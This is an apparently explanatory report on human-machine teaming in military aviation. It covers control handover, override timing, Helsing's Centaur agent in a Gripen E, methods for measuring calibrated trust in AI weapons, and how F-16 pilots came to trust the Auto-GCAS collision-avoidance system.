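The simplest arrangement gives each party the same functions for the whole mission, as on the U-2. The operator always knows who is running the radar and only has to check that the agent is running it well. But a fixed division can't relieve a pilot who is suddenly overloaded, and it keeps the pilot from practicing the agent's tasks. A pilot who hasn't searched with a radar for a year may be slow to notice that the agent is searching badly, and slow to do better after taking over.

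Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss this loss of skill in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast. Rob Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that telling people to check a machine's information is of little use if they have lost the skills to do so. He thinks the airlines have handled the problem well, partly by training people to consider that their instruments may be wrong. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the War College, describes a class exercise in which one group of officers planned without AI, another used AI to look for omissions, and a third used it from the start. He concludes that officers need experience to recognise bad output. He gives no scores, so this is more a teacher's impression than an experimental result.

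Control can instead shift with the operator's workload. A pilot might search with the radar on a quiet leg of the flight and hand the search to the agent when the radio gets busy. The pilot then has to remember who has which function, which makes mode confusion more likely. It also isn't obvious whether the agent should get more work or less when the pilot is overloaded. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a computer model that reduces the agent's authority and slows the arrival of new tasks when workload passes a safety threshold, to prevent unsound decisions. An overloaded pilot supervises the agent poorly but would probably do its work even worse, so taking work away from the agent makes sense only if the work can wait.

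Apart from that threshold, the agent's authority in the model changes at a rate of:

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Shared awareness is how closely the person's picture of the situation matches the agent's. In Maathuis and Cools's example, a person and an AI spend an hour judging whether a cyberattack on air defences would do too much harm to civilians. Trust starts at 0.40, awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so the agent's authority rises at a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18. If uncertainty were as high as 1, the rate would still be slightly above zero. Uncertainty alone therefore can't reduce the agent's authority here; trust or awareness has to fall as well. In the simulation, authority rose cautiously for the first 30 minutes. Then trust collapsed, and the agent abruptly lost its authority.

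No people took part in the simulation, and its designers chose the coefficients, so it can't predict how a real team would behave. It does illustrate late takeover, in which the person gets control back when conditions are already bad. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver, who was never really in control but will get the blame. A better rule would return control early, while the situation is still easy, and wait for the operator to confirm.

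In a blended system, the person and the machine act on the same control at the same time. The carrier-landing aid MAGIC CARPET works somewhat like this, since the software holds the flight path while the pilot makes small corrections to it with the stick. A simple blend is a weighted average:

command = (1 − w) × pilot's input + w × agent's input

Suppose there is a storm straight ahead and w is 0.5, so the pilot's and agent's commands have equal weight. The pilot steers 20 degrees left, and the agent steers 20 degrees right. The result is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0, and the aircraft flies into the storm. Averaging suits small corrections towards a shared goal, but it is a bad way to choose between two alternatives. It is particularly bad for aiming a radar, because the point halfway between two areas of interest may contain nothing useful.

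The operator of a blended system has to track how much of the aircraft's movement comes from the machine, which is hard to feel through a stick. If the agent's input stops, the same push on the stick may suddenly have a different effect. Pilots can also lose practice without realising it, because their hands never leave the controls.

### Centaur in the Gripen

On 28 May 2025, an AI agent called Centaur flew a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. The German company Helsing had trained it by reinforcement learning for combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire missiles at aircraft too far away to see. Helsing (2025) reports that the pilot switched on Centaur, which then had full control of the aircraft's manoeuvres, and that a safety pilot could take control back at any time. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, flew with the agent. The Gripen E has only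 one seat, so the safety pilot was presumably the pilot who had switched Centaur on.

Centaur cued the pilot to fire simulated weapons but did not fire them itself, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). The pilot therefore made the final decision to fire, but the agent had a lot of influence over the shot. Van Diggelen and colleagues set a strict standard, under which a machine's autonomous behaviour must not influence the outcome of a moral decision. Centaur would fail this standard in a real fight, because it would choose both the aircraft's position and when to cue the pilot.

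Flying and shooting are hard to separate in air combat. Suppose Centaur turns towards an opponent to set up a shot and cues the pilot to fire, but the pilot declines. The aircraft is now closer to an enemy who may fire first, which puts pressure on the pilot to follow the cue. The announcements from Saab and Helsing don't explain what Centaur does after a refusal.

On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a real Gripen D with a human pilot. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles between the aircraft, and in some runs cut off command-and-control data, according to Saab's announcement, reproduced in EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* (2025). TWZ adds that an airborne early-warning aircraft supported both sides. Cutting the data was an especially useful test, since an enemy would try to do it. But neither company's announcement said how many engagements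 there were, how many Centaur won, or how often the pilot followed its cues or took back control. Helsing credited Centaur with "human-level capabilities", and Wandt said it was "not a given" that a human pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether either statement is right.

Accounts also differ on whether Centaur or the pilot was flying. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) reported that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that in the third a pilot followed the agent's commands, which would make Centaur an adviser. Saab and Helsing, which were better placed to know, both wrote that the aircraft gave control to Centaur. Perhaps the first two flights were real but used simulated opponents.

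Saab has also developed its own agents. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* describes one that controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios. By late 2026, Saab had been flying such agents on the Gripen E for around two years, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists in October 2026 that the agents were ready for operational use, though AIN reports no test scores to support this. He said the Swedish forces might need only "months, or single digits of years" to absorb them. The Gripen E keeps mission software separate from flight-critical functions, much as the U-2's breaker box did, so new agents can be installed more quickly.

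### When an override helps

An override is useful only if the operator can notice a problem, understand it and act in time. Suppose an agent is flying a fighter at 300 metres per second towards a boundary three kilometres away. The aircraft will reach the boundary in ten seconds. If the pilot needs three seconds to notice, four to work out that the agent isn't going to turn, and two to take control and turn the aircraft, one second is left. If the pilot spends the first two seconds looking at a map, the override comes too late.

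Long-range combat may allow more time than this, but the Gripen pilot can't see the opponent and depends largely on the same sensors that feed Centaur. If the radar is tracking a decoy, the pilot and the agent will probably both be fooled. An override therefore protects much better against an agent's bad decisions than against bad data.

The pilot also has to be watching the agent. Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, told journalists that a combat agent would give the pilot "a lot of free brain power" to do other things. This is a good reason to want the agent, but Saab can't also count the attention a pilot gives to those other things as supervision of the agent.

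Familiarity should help, because people get better at predicting a system's responses as they work with it, as van Diggelen and colleagues point out. But frequent updates could undo some of this, since a pilot used to an earlier version of the agent may override the new one for the wrong reasons. Antoine Bordes of Helsing called the ability to change and update the model one of the project's key successes. Saab's new computing centre can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time its older processors took for 1,200 runs, and the company wants to use it for continuous improvement.

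An override can do harm even when the pilot uses it in time. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, warns that sceptical service members may intervene so often that they lose the benefits of the AI. Removing the override solves that problem and avoids pretending that a busy person is in charge. But designers and commanders must then build in all the protection beforehand, when they know least about the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues see the same trade-off between control in advance, which allows time to think, and control in the moment, which allows better information. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes.

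In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue for moving further from moment-to-moment control as machines become more autonomous. People would command machines much as officers command subordinates, by stating the purpose, setting limits and leaving the details to the machine. This suits an aircraft whose radio link may fail. But officers can delegate this way because they and their subordinates share an understanding of the task, and Hepworth and colleagues rate machines' ability to meet several principles of this kind of command as "Yes and No".

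The safest approach is probably to design the limits on the AI as if operators had no override, and then to add one. These limits might include a guaranteed share of radar time, a boundary the aircraft can't cross, and run-time assurance, in which a simpler program takes over near a safety limit. The override covers problems that the designers didn't foresee. It shouldn't count as protection against a particular danger until someone has measured how often ordinary operators use it in time.

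### Whether people will take orders from machines

Military writers call a team in which people direct machines a "centaur", after the mythical creature with a human head and a horse's body. Sparrow and Adam Henschke, a philosopher at the University of Twente, expect that more teams will be "minotaurs", in which an AI makes the decisions and people do the physical work. Helsing's Centaur doesn't quite fit the definition of a centaur, since it flew the aircraft and cued the pilot to shoot. Segertoft insists that the pilot is still the commander, which is true at least in that the pilot can take back control.

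Lushenko and Sparrow surveyed US military cadets about these arrangements. Lushenko said in the podcast that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur teams about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. This suggests they start out warier of teams led by machines, but he gave no sample size or percentages, so it isn't clear how much warier. He added that senior officers have learned to support AI systems they don't trust, because military leaders present the technology as essential for staying ahead of an adversary. If so, an officer's support for a system is weak evidence of whether that officer would leave it alone or keep interfering.

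Lushenko's study of senior officers has a clearer design. In October 2023, he ran a conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Participants in such experiments judge descriptions of systems whose features vary, which lets the researcher estimate how much each feature matters. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko varied nine attributes, covering how the military uses the AI, what results it gets and who oversees it. He found that the officers trusted AI more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, left people a degree of control and was subject to international oversight.

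Lushenko asked about strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad, rather than about radars or missiles. He thinks the results probably apply to lower levels of war too, because the officers' jobs involve connecting tactics to strategy. But the officers judged descriptions and never had to take control from an agent in a hurry, so a switch that nobody could use in time might have reassured them just as much.

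## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Calibrated trust must rise and fall with a system's performance, which makes it a harder aim than simply raising trust. An armed force that only tries to raise trust can easily do so without making the system safer, for example by adding a switch that reassures officers but that nobody can use in time. Konaev and colleagues argue that more reliable and robust machines are necessary for calibrated trust but not sufficient, because operators differ in their attitudes and experience and the conditions around them keep changing.

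### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. Their definition of trust applies only where the person is vulnerable. This is awkward for laboratory research, because a volunteer whose simulated drone crashes faces none of the danger of a pilot who depends on an agent to spot fighters.

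Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, while other researchers have defined it as an intention, such as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of relying on someone. In Lee and See's account, an operator's beliefs about a machine produce an attitude towards it, which leads to an intention to use the machine or not. The operator then acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all interfere before the operator acts.

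Trusting a system too much or too little can both cause harm. Overtrust leads to misuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

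Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A radar agent might find 95 percent of launchers in open desert and 50 percent in forest, while a pilot expects it to find 75 percent in desert and 70 percent in forest. If she flies equally often over both, her average expectation is correct, at 72.5 percent. But her trust drops by only 5 points from desert to forest, while the agent's performance drops by 45. She will waste effort double-checking it over the desert and miss launchers in the forest.

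Specificity describes which functions and conditions a person's trust applies to. A pilot whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the agent to find launchers but not fighters. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, it will fall when an enemy starts jamming the radar and recover when the jamming stops. The operator in the Brookings example knew only that her machine was 90 percent accurate, with no separate figures for clear weather and fog.

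Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust: performance (the machine's record), process (an understanding of how the machine works) and purpose (knowledge of what its designers built it for). They cite evidence that trust with only one of these bases is fragile. This is a problem for learned agents, because a pilot cannot interpret their parameters and has to rely mainly on their record, which one bad flight may spoil.

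Recruiting sceptics of automation wouldn't necessarily help. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, when the automation's reliability was constant, people highly prone to complacency about automation noticed 53.4 percent of its failures, while those less prone to it noticed 18.7 percent. Trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, though Lee and See offer this only as an idea worth investigating.

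### When the operator improves on the machine

An agent names the type of each vehicle in a series of radar images, and an operator either accepts its answer or substitutes her own. Only one answer is correct for each image. There are four possible outcomes:

| Agent | Operator | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Right |
| Right | Rejects | Wrong |
| Wrong | Accepts | Wrong |
| Wrong | Rejects | Right if the operator's own answer is right |

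The team's accuracy is therefore:

team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)·h

Here p is how often the agent is right, a is how often the operator accepts its right answers, b is how often she accepts its wrong ones, and h is how often her own answer is right after she rejects a wrong one. The first term of the sum is the share of cases in which she accepts a right answer, and the second is the share in which she rejects a wrong answer and corrects it.

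Suppose the agent labels 90 percent of images correctly. The operator accepts 98 percent of its right answers, and when she replaces a wrong one, her own answer is right 60 percent of the time. If she accepts 80 percent of the wrong answers, the team scores 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.894, slightly worse than the agent alone. In every thousand images, she changes 18 right answers to wrong ones and corrects only 12 wrong ones. If she accepts only 30 percent of the wrong answers, she still loses 18 right answers but corrects 42 wrong ones, and the team scores 0.924. The team does as well as the agent alone when she accepts 70 percent of the wrong answers.

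Trusting the agent more or less across the board can't produce this gain, and calibration on average is of little use if the operator can't tell right answers from wrong ones. An operator who knows that the agent is right 90 percent of the time might accept 90 percent of its answers, chosen at random. Her trust looks perfectly calibrated, but a and b are both 0.9, and the team scores only 0.816. The team would score 0.90 if she accepted everything.

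How much an operator helps also depends on how accurate the agent is. The operator who accepts 80 percent of wrong answers slightly lowers the team's accuracy when the agent is right 90 percent of the time. When the agent is right only 60 percent of the time, she raises the team's accuracy to 63.6 percent. As agents improve, operators have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones to add anything to the team's accuracy.

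The number of possible answers also matters. If the agent only has to classify a radar track as a real target or a decoy, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. Then h is 1, and even the undiscerning operator brings the team to 0.902.

The formula also gives every mistake the same weight, though in war some do more harm than others. Mistaking a tank for a truck may mean losing a target, while mistaking a school bus for a tank may kill children. An armed force might reasonably accept a lower overall score to avoid the second mistake.

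### Questionnaires

The simplest way to find out whether operators trust a machine is to ask them. Jian and colleagues published a 12-item scale for this in 2000. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) used the first five items to score distrust and the other seven to score trust. The distrust items include "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", according to *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), a study of software that turns ordinary questions into database queries. The wording is general enough to suit both pedestrians facing driverless cars and people checking database queries, but it suits weapons less well. A soldier who trusts a radar jammer may still agree that it is deceptive, because it is meant to deceive the enemy, and the scale would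 count that answer as distrust.

The nine-item Trust of Automated Systems Test, from 2020, separates how well users understand a system from how well they think it performs, according to *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023). This distinction helps because a soldier who rates a system's performance highly without understanding it may come to trust it too much.

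Neither scale measures calibration by itself. Judging whether a trust score of 5 out of 7 is too high or too low requires comparing it with the machine's performance, which is measured in different units. Researchers can still check whether scores fall when the machine gets worse. A scale by Kristin Schaefer comes closer to measuring calibration because respondents estimate what percentage of the time a machine is, for example, reliable. If a soldier answers 90% and the machine has been reliable 70% of the time, she has overestimated its reliability by 20 percentage points.

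Arguably, though, an estimate of reliability is a belief about the machine rather than an attitude towards it. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) contrasts Schaefer's scale with another whose items include "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". A soldier could rate a robot as highly reliable and still feel uneasy near it.

Respondents may also interpret the same words differently, so Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, suggest that researchers define their terms and brief people consistently beforehand. Comparing studies is even harder because many researchers write their own questions. In the research on robots reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5 percent of studies used questions written by the researchers and 20.6 percent used validated scales.

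*Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* (Lee, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic problem: research on trust in automation has traditionally assumed that a person supervises a machine in a single setting and that trust runs only from the person to the machine. These assumptions fit an autopilot better than an agent that shares a radar with its pilot and changes tasks during the flight.

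### Ratings during the mission

An operator's trust may change several times before she fills out a questionnaire. Hartzler and colleagues devised the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) to track trust during a task. In their experiment, 28 people directed simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies, while software suggested routes of varying quality. Participants rated their trust in the suggestions from 1 to 5 and could change the rating with a keystroke at any time. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after each rating, and a researcher verbally reminded participants who ignored it for a minute.

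The researchers then compared the ratings with behaviour. They took accepting a suggestion unread as a sign of high trust, reading it first as moderately low trust, and rejecting it unread as very low trust. Ratings and behaviour were related, as Hartzler and colleagues had predicted, but the evidence is limited. Participants read 81 percent of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding, and accepted a set unread only 23 times. They had time to check nearly everything, so they seldom had to rely on the machine.

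Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put CONS on a tablet in an F-16 simulator, where 14 military pilots and 14 novices directed four collaborative combat aircraft against enemy air defences. CONS ratings were higher when the system was better at telling targets from decoys. The ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with a modified version of Schaefer's scale, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The two measures therefore share about a third of their variation, which suggests that they capture related things but that neither can replace the other.

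Part of the link with the system's accuracy may come from how Scielzo and Lin scored the ratings. They gave more weight to ratings made soon after participants learned whether a target had been real. Such a score reflects how people react to feedback on the machine's performance, and in combat that feedback may arrive late or never.

Neither experiment found a significant link between CONS ratings and success at the task. This may not be a fault in CONS, since trust improves results only when operators trust the right outputs. In the F-16 simulator, scores on the modified Schaefer scale rose with success at identifying targets. But a more accurate system would raise both, so the correlation doesn't show that trusting the system helped the operators.

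### Behaviour, gaze and heart rate

Researchers can record behaviour without interrupting anybody. A simulator can log every suggestion that a pilot accepts, checks or rejects, and every time she switches the agent off. But an overall acceptance rate doesn't show how well an operator distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The operator who let through only 30 percent of the agent's mistakes accepted 91.2 percent of its answers overall. Someone who accepted answers at random could have the same acceptance rate, but her team would score 0.826 instead of 0.924. To tell these operators apart, researchers need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. They can calculate these rates in a simulator, where they know which answers are right, but often can't in a war.

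Workload also distorts behaviour. Hartzler and colleagues note that operators with time to spare check almost everything, while overloaded ones accept suggestions they don't trust. A useful test must keep operators busy enough that checking takes time from other tasks, but not so busy that they can't check at all.

Trust can also show in behaviour other than accepting a machine's suggestions. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, cite research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car ahead. A pilot whose AI agent watches for fighters might choose a riskier route, even if she checks the agent's warnings as carefully as before. Christianson and colleagues want armed forces to consider monitoring their operators as well as the AI, as carmakers increasingly do with cameras that check whether drivers are paying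 attention.

Eye tracking would measure trust continuously without operators having to think about it. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) tried it with recordings from the tornado experiment in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*. They expected trusting people to look longer at the important parts of the screen and distrustful people to look around more erratically. The reverse is equally plausible, because a pilot who stares at the agent's display may suspect a mistake.

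Gibbs and colleagues also needed examples of high and low trust to train a computer model. They took these largely from the CONS ratings, which had several problems that could affect the model too. The researchers had already excluded three of the 31 people recruited for not following the instructions, including one who refused to update the rating. They then dropped another six for ratings that hardly varied, but some of those six may simply have had steady trust, which a working measure should recognise. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022) looked for objective signs of trust in a dogfight scenario, with nine evaluation pilots.

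Bodily signals are harder to interpret, since a pilot's heart may race for many reasons. In the F-16 simulator, Scielzo and Lin lost much of their wristband data to equipment problems and experimenters' mistakes. The remaining data showed a statistically significant difference in heart rate around the moments when pilots learned whether the system had been right. But the difference was less than a tenth of the ordinary variation, far too small to reveal what one pilot is thinking at a given moment.

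Mental workload isn't a good substitute for trust either. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that a heavier load may signal falling trust, but in the experiment they drew on, doubling the number of drones and enlarging the search area did not significantly change the trust ratings. Researchers probably learn most by combining measures and looking for mismatches between them. If a soldier reports full trust but checks every output, he may be telling the researchers what he thinks they want to hear.

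### The Army's questionnaire for AI weapons

In 2023, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). It develops ways to establish that AI systems are trustworthy before the armed forces field them, emphasizing how people and machines interact. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. In April 2025, CaTE published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It covers both operators' trust and the weapons' trustworthiness, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026).

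An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey was assigned to measure soldiers' trust in AI weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that the data behind existing scales came mainly from civilians and from young military personnel with little experience of soldiering. The laboratory consulted experts from West Point and wrote new questions that let soldiers choose between an AI and a fellow soldier, or "battle buddy". The questions concerned tasks that can get people killed, such as staying hidden, providing covering fire, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision.

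The laboratory gathered data from 114 soldiers at six events, which ranged from a tabletop war game to live firing with armed drones and a four-legged robot that carried a gun. Researchers also spent a month with soldiers around one set of exercises, recording them with body cameras and microphones as they planned, fought mock battles and discussed the results. The real equipment was less dependable than a simulation. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones broke. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers working with it managed to align the weapon's sights and finish a round of practice. A trust questionnaire should be able to measure soldiers' trust after breakdowns like these.

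To check the questionnaire, the team used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers tend to vary together. One group concerned whether the machine worked and followed the mission plan, another concerned negligence and danger, and a third compared the machine with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because positive questions about trust counted negatively in it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not measure trust clearly, and suggested that confusing questions, including some that asked two things at once, may be part of the reason. The analysis used data from 67 soldiers across three events, a small sample for this method.

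Another weakness of comparing the AI with a battle buddy is that the answer depends on the buddy. A soldier with an excellent partner might turn down a good machine, while one with a poor partner might prefer a mediocre machine, and both could be right. The comparison may help decide who should do a job, but to find out whether soldiers' trust is calibrated, the Army still has to compare their answers with the machine's performance.

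### Reliable weapons that ignore civilians

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that a weapon's reliability is only part of what makes it trustworthy. He describes a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but ignores nearby civilians. The laws of war often require an attacker to hold back even when a weapon could destroy its target. A system that strikes less reliably because it holds back near civilians may therefore deserve more trust than one that ignores them.

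Wood draws on Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who distinguish performance trust, the belief that someone or something is reliable and capable, from moral trust, the belief that they are sincere and ethical. Malle and Ullman's 16-item scale measures both. *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) used only the performance half, which was reasonable for an experiment in which people and a robot traced a path together. A researcher who used only that half to study a weapon could record high trust in the kind of system that worries Wood.

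Testers can deal with part of this objection by changing what counts as a right answer. Suppose a system attacks 100 vehicles and hits 95, but ten of those hits are unlawful because of the danger to civilians. Its accuracy is 95 percent if every hit counts as correct, and 85 percent if the unlawful hits count as errors because the system should have held fire. Operators should use the second figure when they decide how far to trust the system.

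But somebody still has to decide how much danger to civilians is too much, and an accuracy score can't determine that. Wood adds that whether a system is trustworthy may depend on the mission. Peacekeepers might distrust a highly lethal drone that an army unit fighting a comparable enemy would trust. He also admits that calling a machine ethical is awkward and that it is unclear how an AI could be sincere. Moral trust probably makes more sense as trust in the people who design the weapon and decide where to use it.

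Webb and Hunt would leave such value judgements to people. If a robot watching a building finds a civilian who needs help to escape, they think it should ideally let a human teammate decide what to do. They also argue that the trust a team needs varies during a mission, and that the aim should be trust that is good enough for the task at hand. When trust falls short, the team can try to build it, or the person can take more control so that the task requires less trust in the machine. Taking more control doesn't require anyone to change their mind about the robot, but it works only if the person has the time and a working radio link.

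### Operators as handlers

Wood proposes treating the operators of unpredictable AI as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. In Wood's view, operators likewise need familiarity with an AI system more than they need transparency.

He would therefore bring handlers in while developers are still training the system. They would see what data it learns from and what mistakes it makes, and would try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether using the system was lawful and safe, and would be responsible for what it did. Afterwards they would help with repairs and have some say over retraining. The U-2 pilot Vudu couldn't have been a handler in this sense, because he could not override ARTUµ's control of the radar.

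Wood accepts that the comparison with dogs has limits. A mistake in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. Bad data or electronic attack may cause such a mistake, whereas a dog might fail out of fear. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. As a remedy, he suggests pairing handlers with the software, which survives when they lose the aircraft or vehicle that carries it.

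The comparison may be weakest on the handler's feel for when something is wrong, which is the point that matters most to Wood. A nervous dog usually shows it, but a learned agent may go wrong without any outward sign, and retraining may change its behaviour enough to make the handler's experience misleading. Webb and Hunt warn that someone who imagines a robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, misunderstands the fairly simple routines that control it.

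Wood nonetheless wants handlers to regard AI systems as teammates, whether or not the systems are agents in the philosophical sense. He thinks it is risky, and perhaps negligent, to use an opaque and unpredictable system the way one uses a hammer. A handler who thinks of it as a partner with some independence should be better prepared for surprises. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, give a more practical reason. They describe a newer approach that treats the machine as a teammate with abilities to exploit, rather than a source of weaknesses that people must compensate for. They also warn about overtrust, which they blame for friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot air defence system.

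Ben Shneiderman's worry that the word "teammate" misleads users applies here too, since people often expect loyalty and common sense from one. But Wood's practical advice doesn't depend on the word. An armed force could call an agent a tool and still have operators help train it and try to break it.

It could also test whether the advice works by comparing operators who took part in the agent's training with operators who received the finished product and ordinary instruction. If Wood is right, the first group should accept fewer of the agent's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct answers. Wood offers his proposal as a sketch and doesn't report such an experiment.

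## What experiments show about building trust

Nobody has yet tested Wood's handler proposal, but researchers have studied other ways of building trust, some with military pilots in real aircraft. The longest record comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control of a fighter about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The US Air Force fielded it on the F-16 in 2014, according to *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*. Auto-GCAS follows fixed rules, so pilots can predict it more easily than a learned agent. But squadron pilots have flown with it for years, whereas many trust experiments last only a few hours.

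### Why the ground-collision system acts so late

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high G-forces. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 percent of aircraft losses to such crashes. Another article from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) gives the same share of deaths but attributes about half of F-16 losses to ground collisions. The 26 percent figure may also cover other types of aircraft.

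Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that this wasn't enough because the warnings were prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot can't respond to them, and a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly. Auto-GCAS therefore flies the recovery itself. Its designers gave it three rules, in order of priority: it must not harm the pilot or the aircraft, it must not interfere with the mission, and it must avoid the ground. Avoiding the ground comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and it can't protect them if it annoys them into doing so.

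The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile built from stored elevation data. As soon as the path touches the profile, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at their own comfort limit, to find out how late the recovery should start. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the engineers spot pull-ups that came earlier or later than intended. The system has to act within the "nuisance budget", which begins when pilots would no longer regard a recovery as a nuisance and ends when even the hardest pull-up could not keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

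Previous efforts had defined nuisance by height above the ground, but time works better. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second. In a 5-G pull-up, about 4 G bends the flight path and the rest offsets gravity. The aircraft then follows a curve with a radius of 250² ÷ (4 × 9.8), or about 1,590 metres, and loses 1,590 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 210 metres, before it levels out. At 210 metres above flat ground it is 1.7 seconds from impact, so this is the last chance to pull up. In a gentle 5-degree descent at the same speed, the pull-up needs only about 6 metres, and at 210 metres the aircraft is still nearly ten seconds from the ground. A system that always acted at 210 metres would be barely in time in the dive and would infuriate the pilot in the gentle descent. (A real aircraft needs extra room, because it takes time to roll upright and build up to 5 G.)

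### How F-16 pilots came to trust it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about why they trusted an automatic system for avoiding ground collisions. The main reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots had also seen that it was reliable in tests, and its designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of ground collision that had happened before. The pilots liked that the recovery manoeuvre matched their training. They also valued two chevrons on the head-up display that move together as the aircraft nears the point of recovery, because these helped them anticipate what the system would do. The interviews can't show how much each factor mattered, and test pilots understand new equipment far better than most of its eventual users.

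A field study of the system in ordinary squadrons sampled about 500 F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021) summarises the results by year in *Trust Research in AFRL*. The activation rate is the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery.

| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Activation rate | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
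| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high and universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain about it. Some units flew with it switched off. But stories of rescues were already spreading. The first was about an F-16 over Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the system rolled the aircraft upright and raised its nose with a few thousand feet to spare. "The next thing I remember is just waking up and hearing 'recover,'" the student said in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*. The Air Force had the rescue on video, and Lyons calls it the tipping point for trust in the second year.

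By the third year, all the pilots trusted the system, even though about two-thirds had never experienced an activation. They must have based their trust largely on other people's experience, on training, and on practice with a related system that flies a recovery when the pilot asks for one. This is encouraging for armed forces that need pilots to trust equipment they rarely see in action. It also means a misleading story or video could spread unwarranted trust just as widely.

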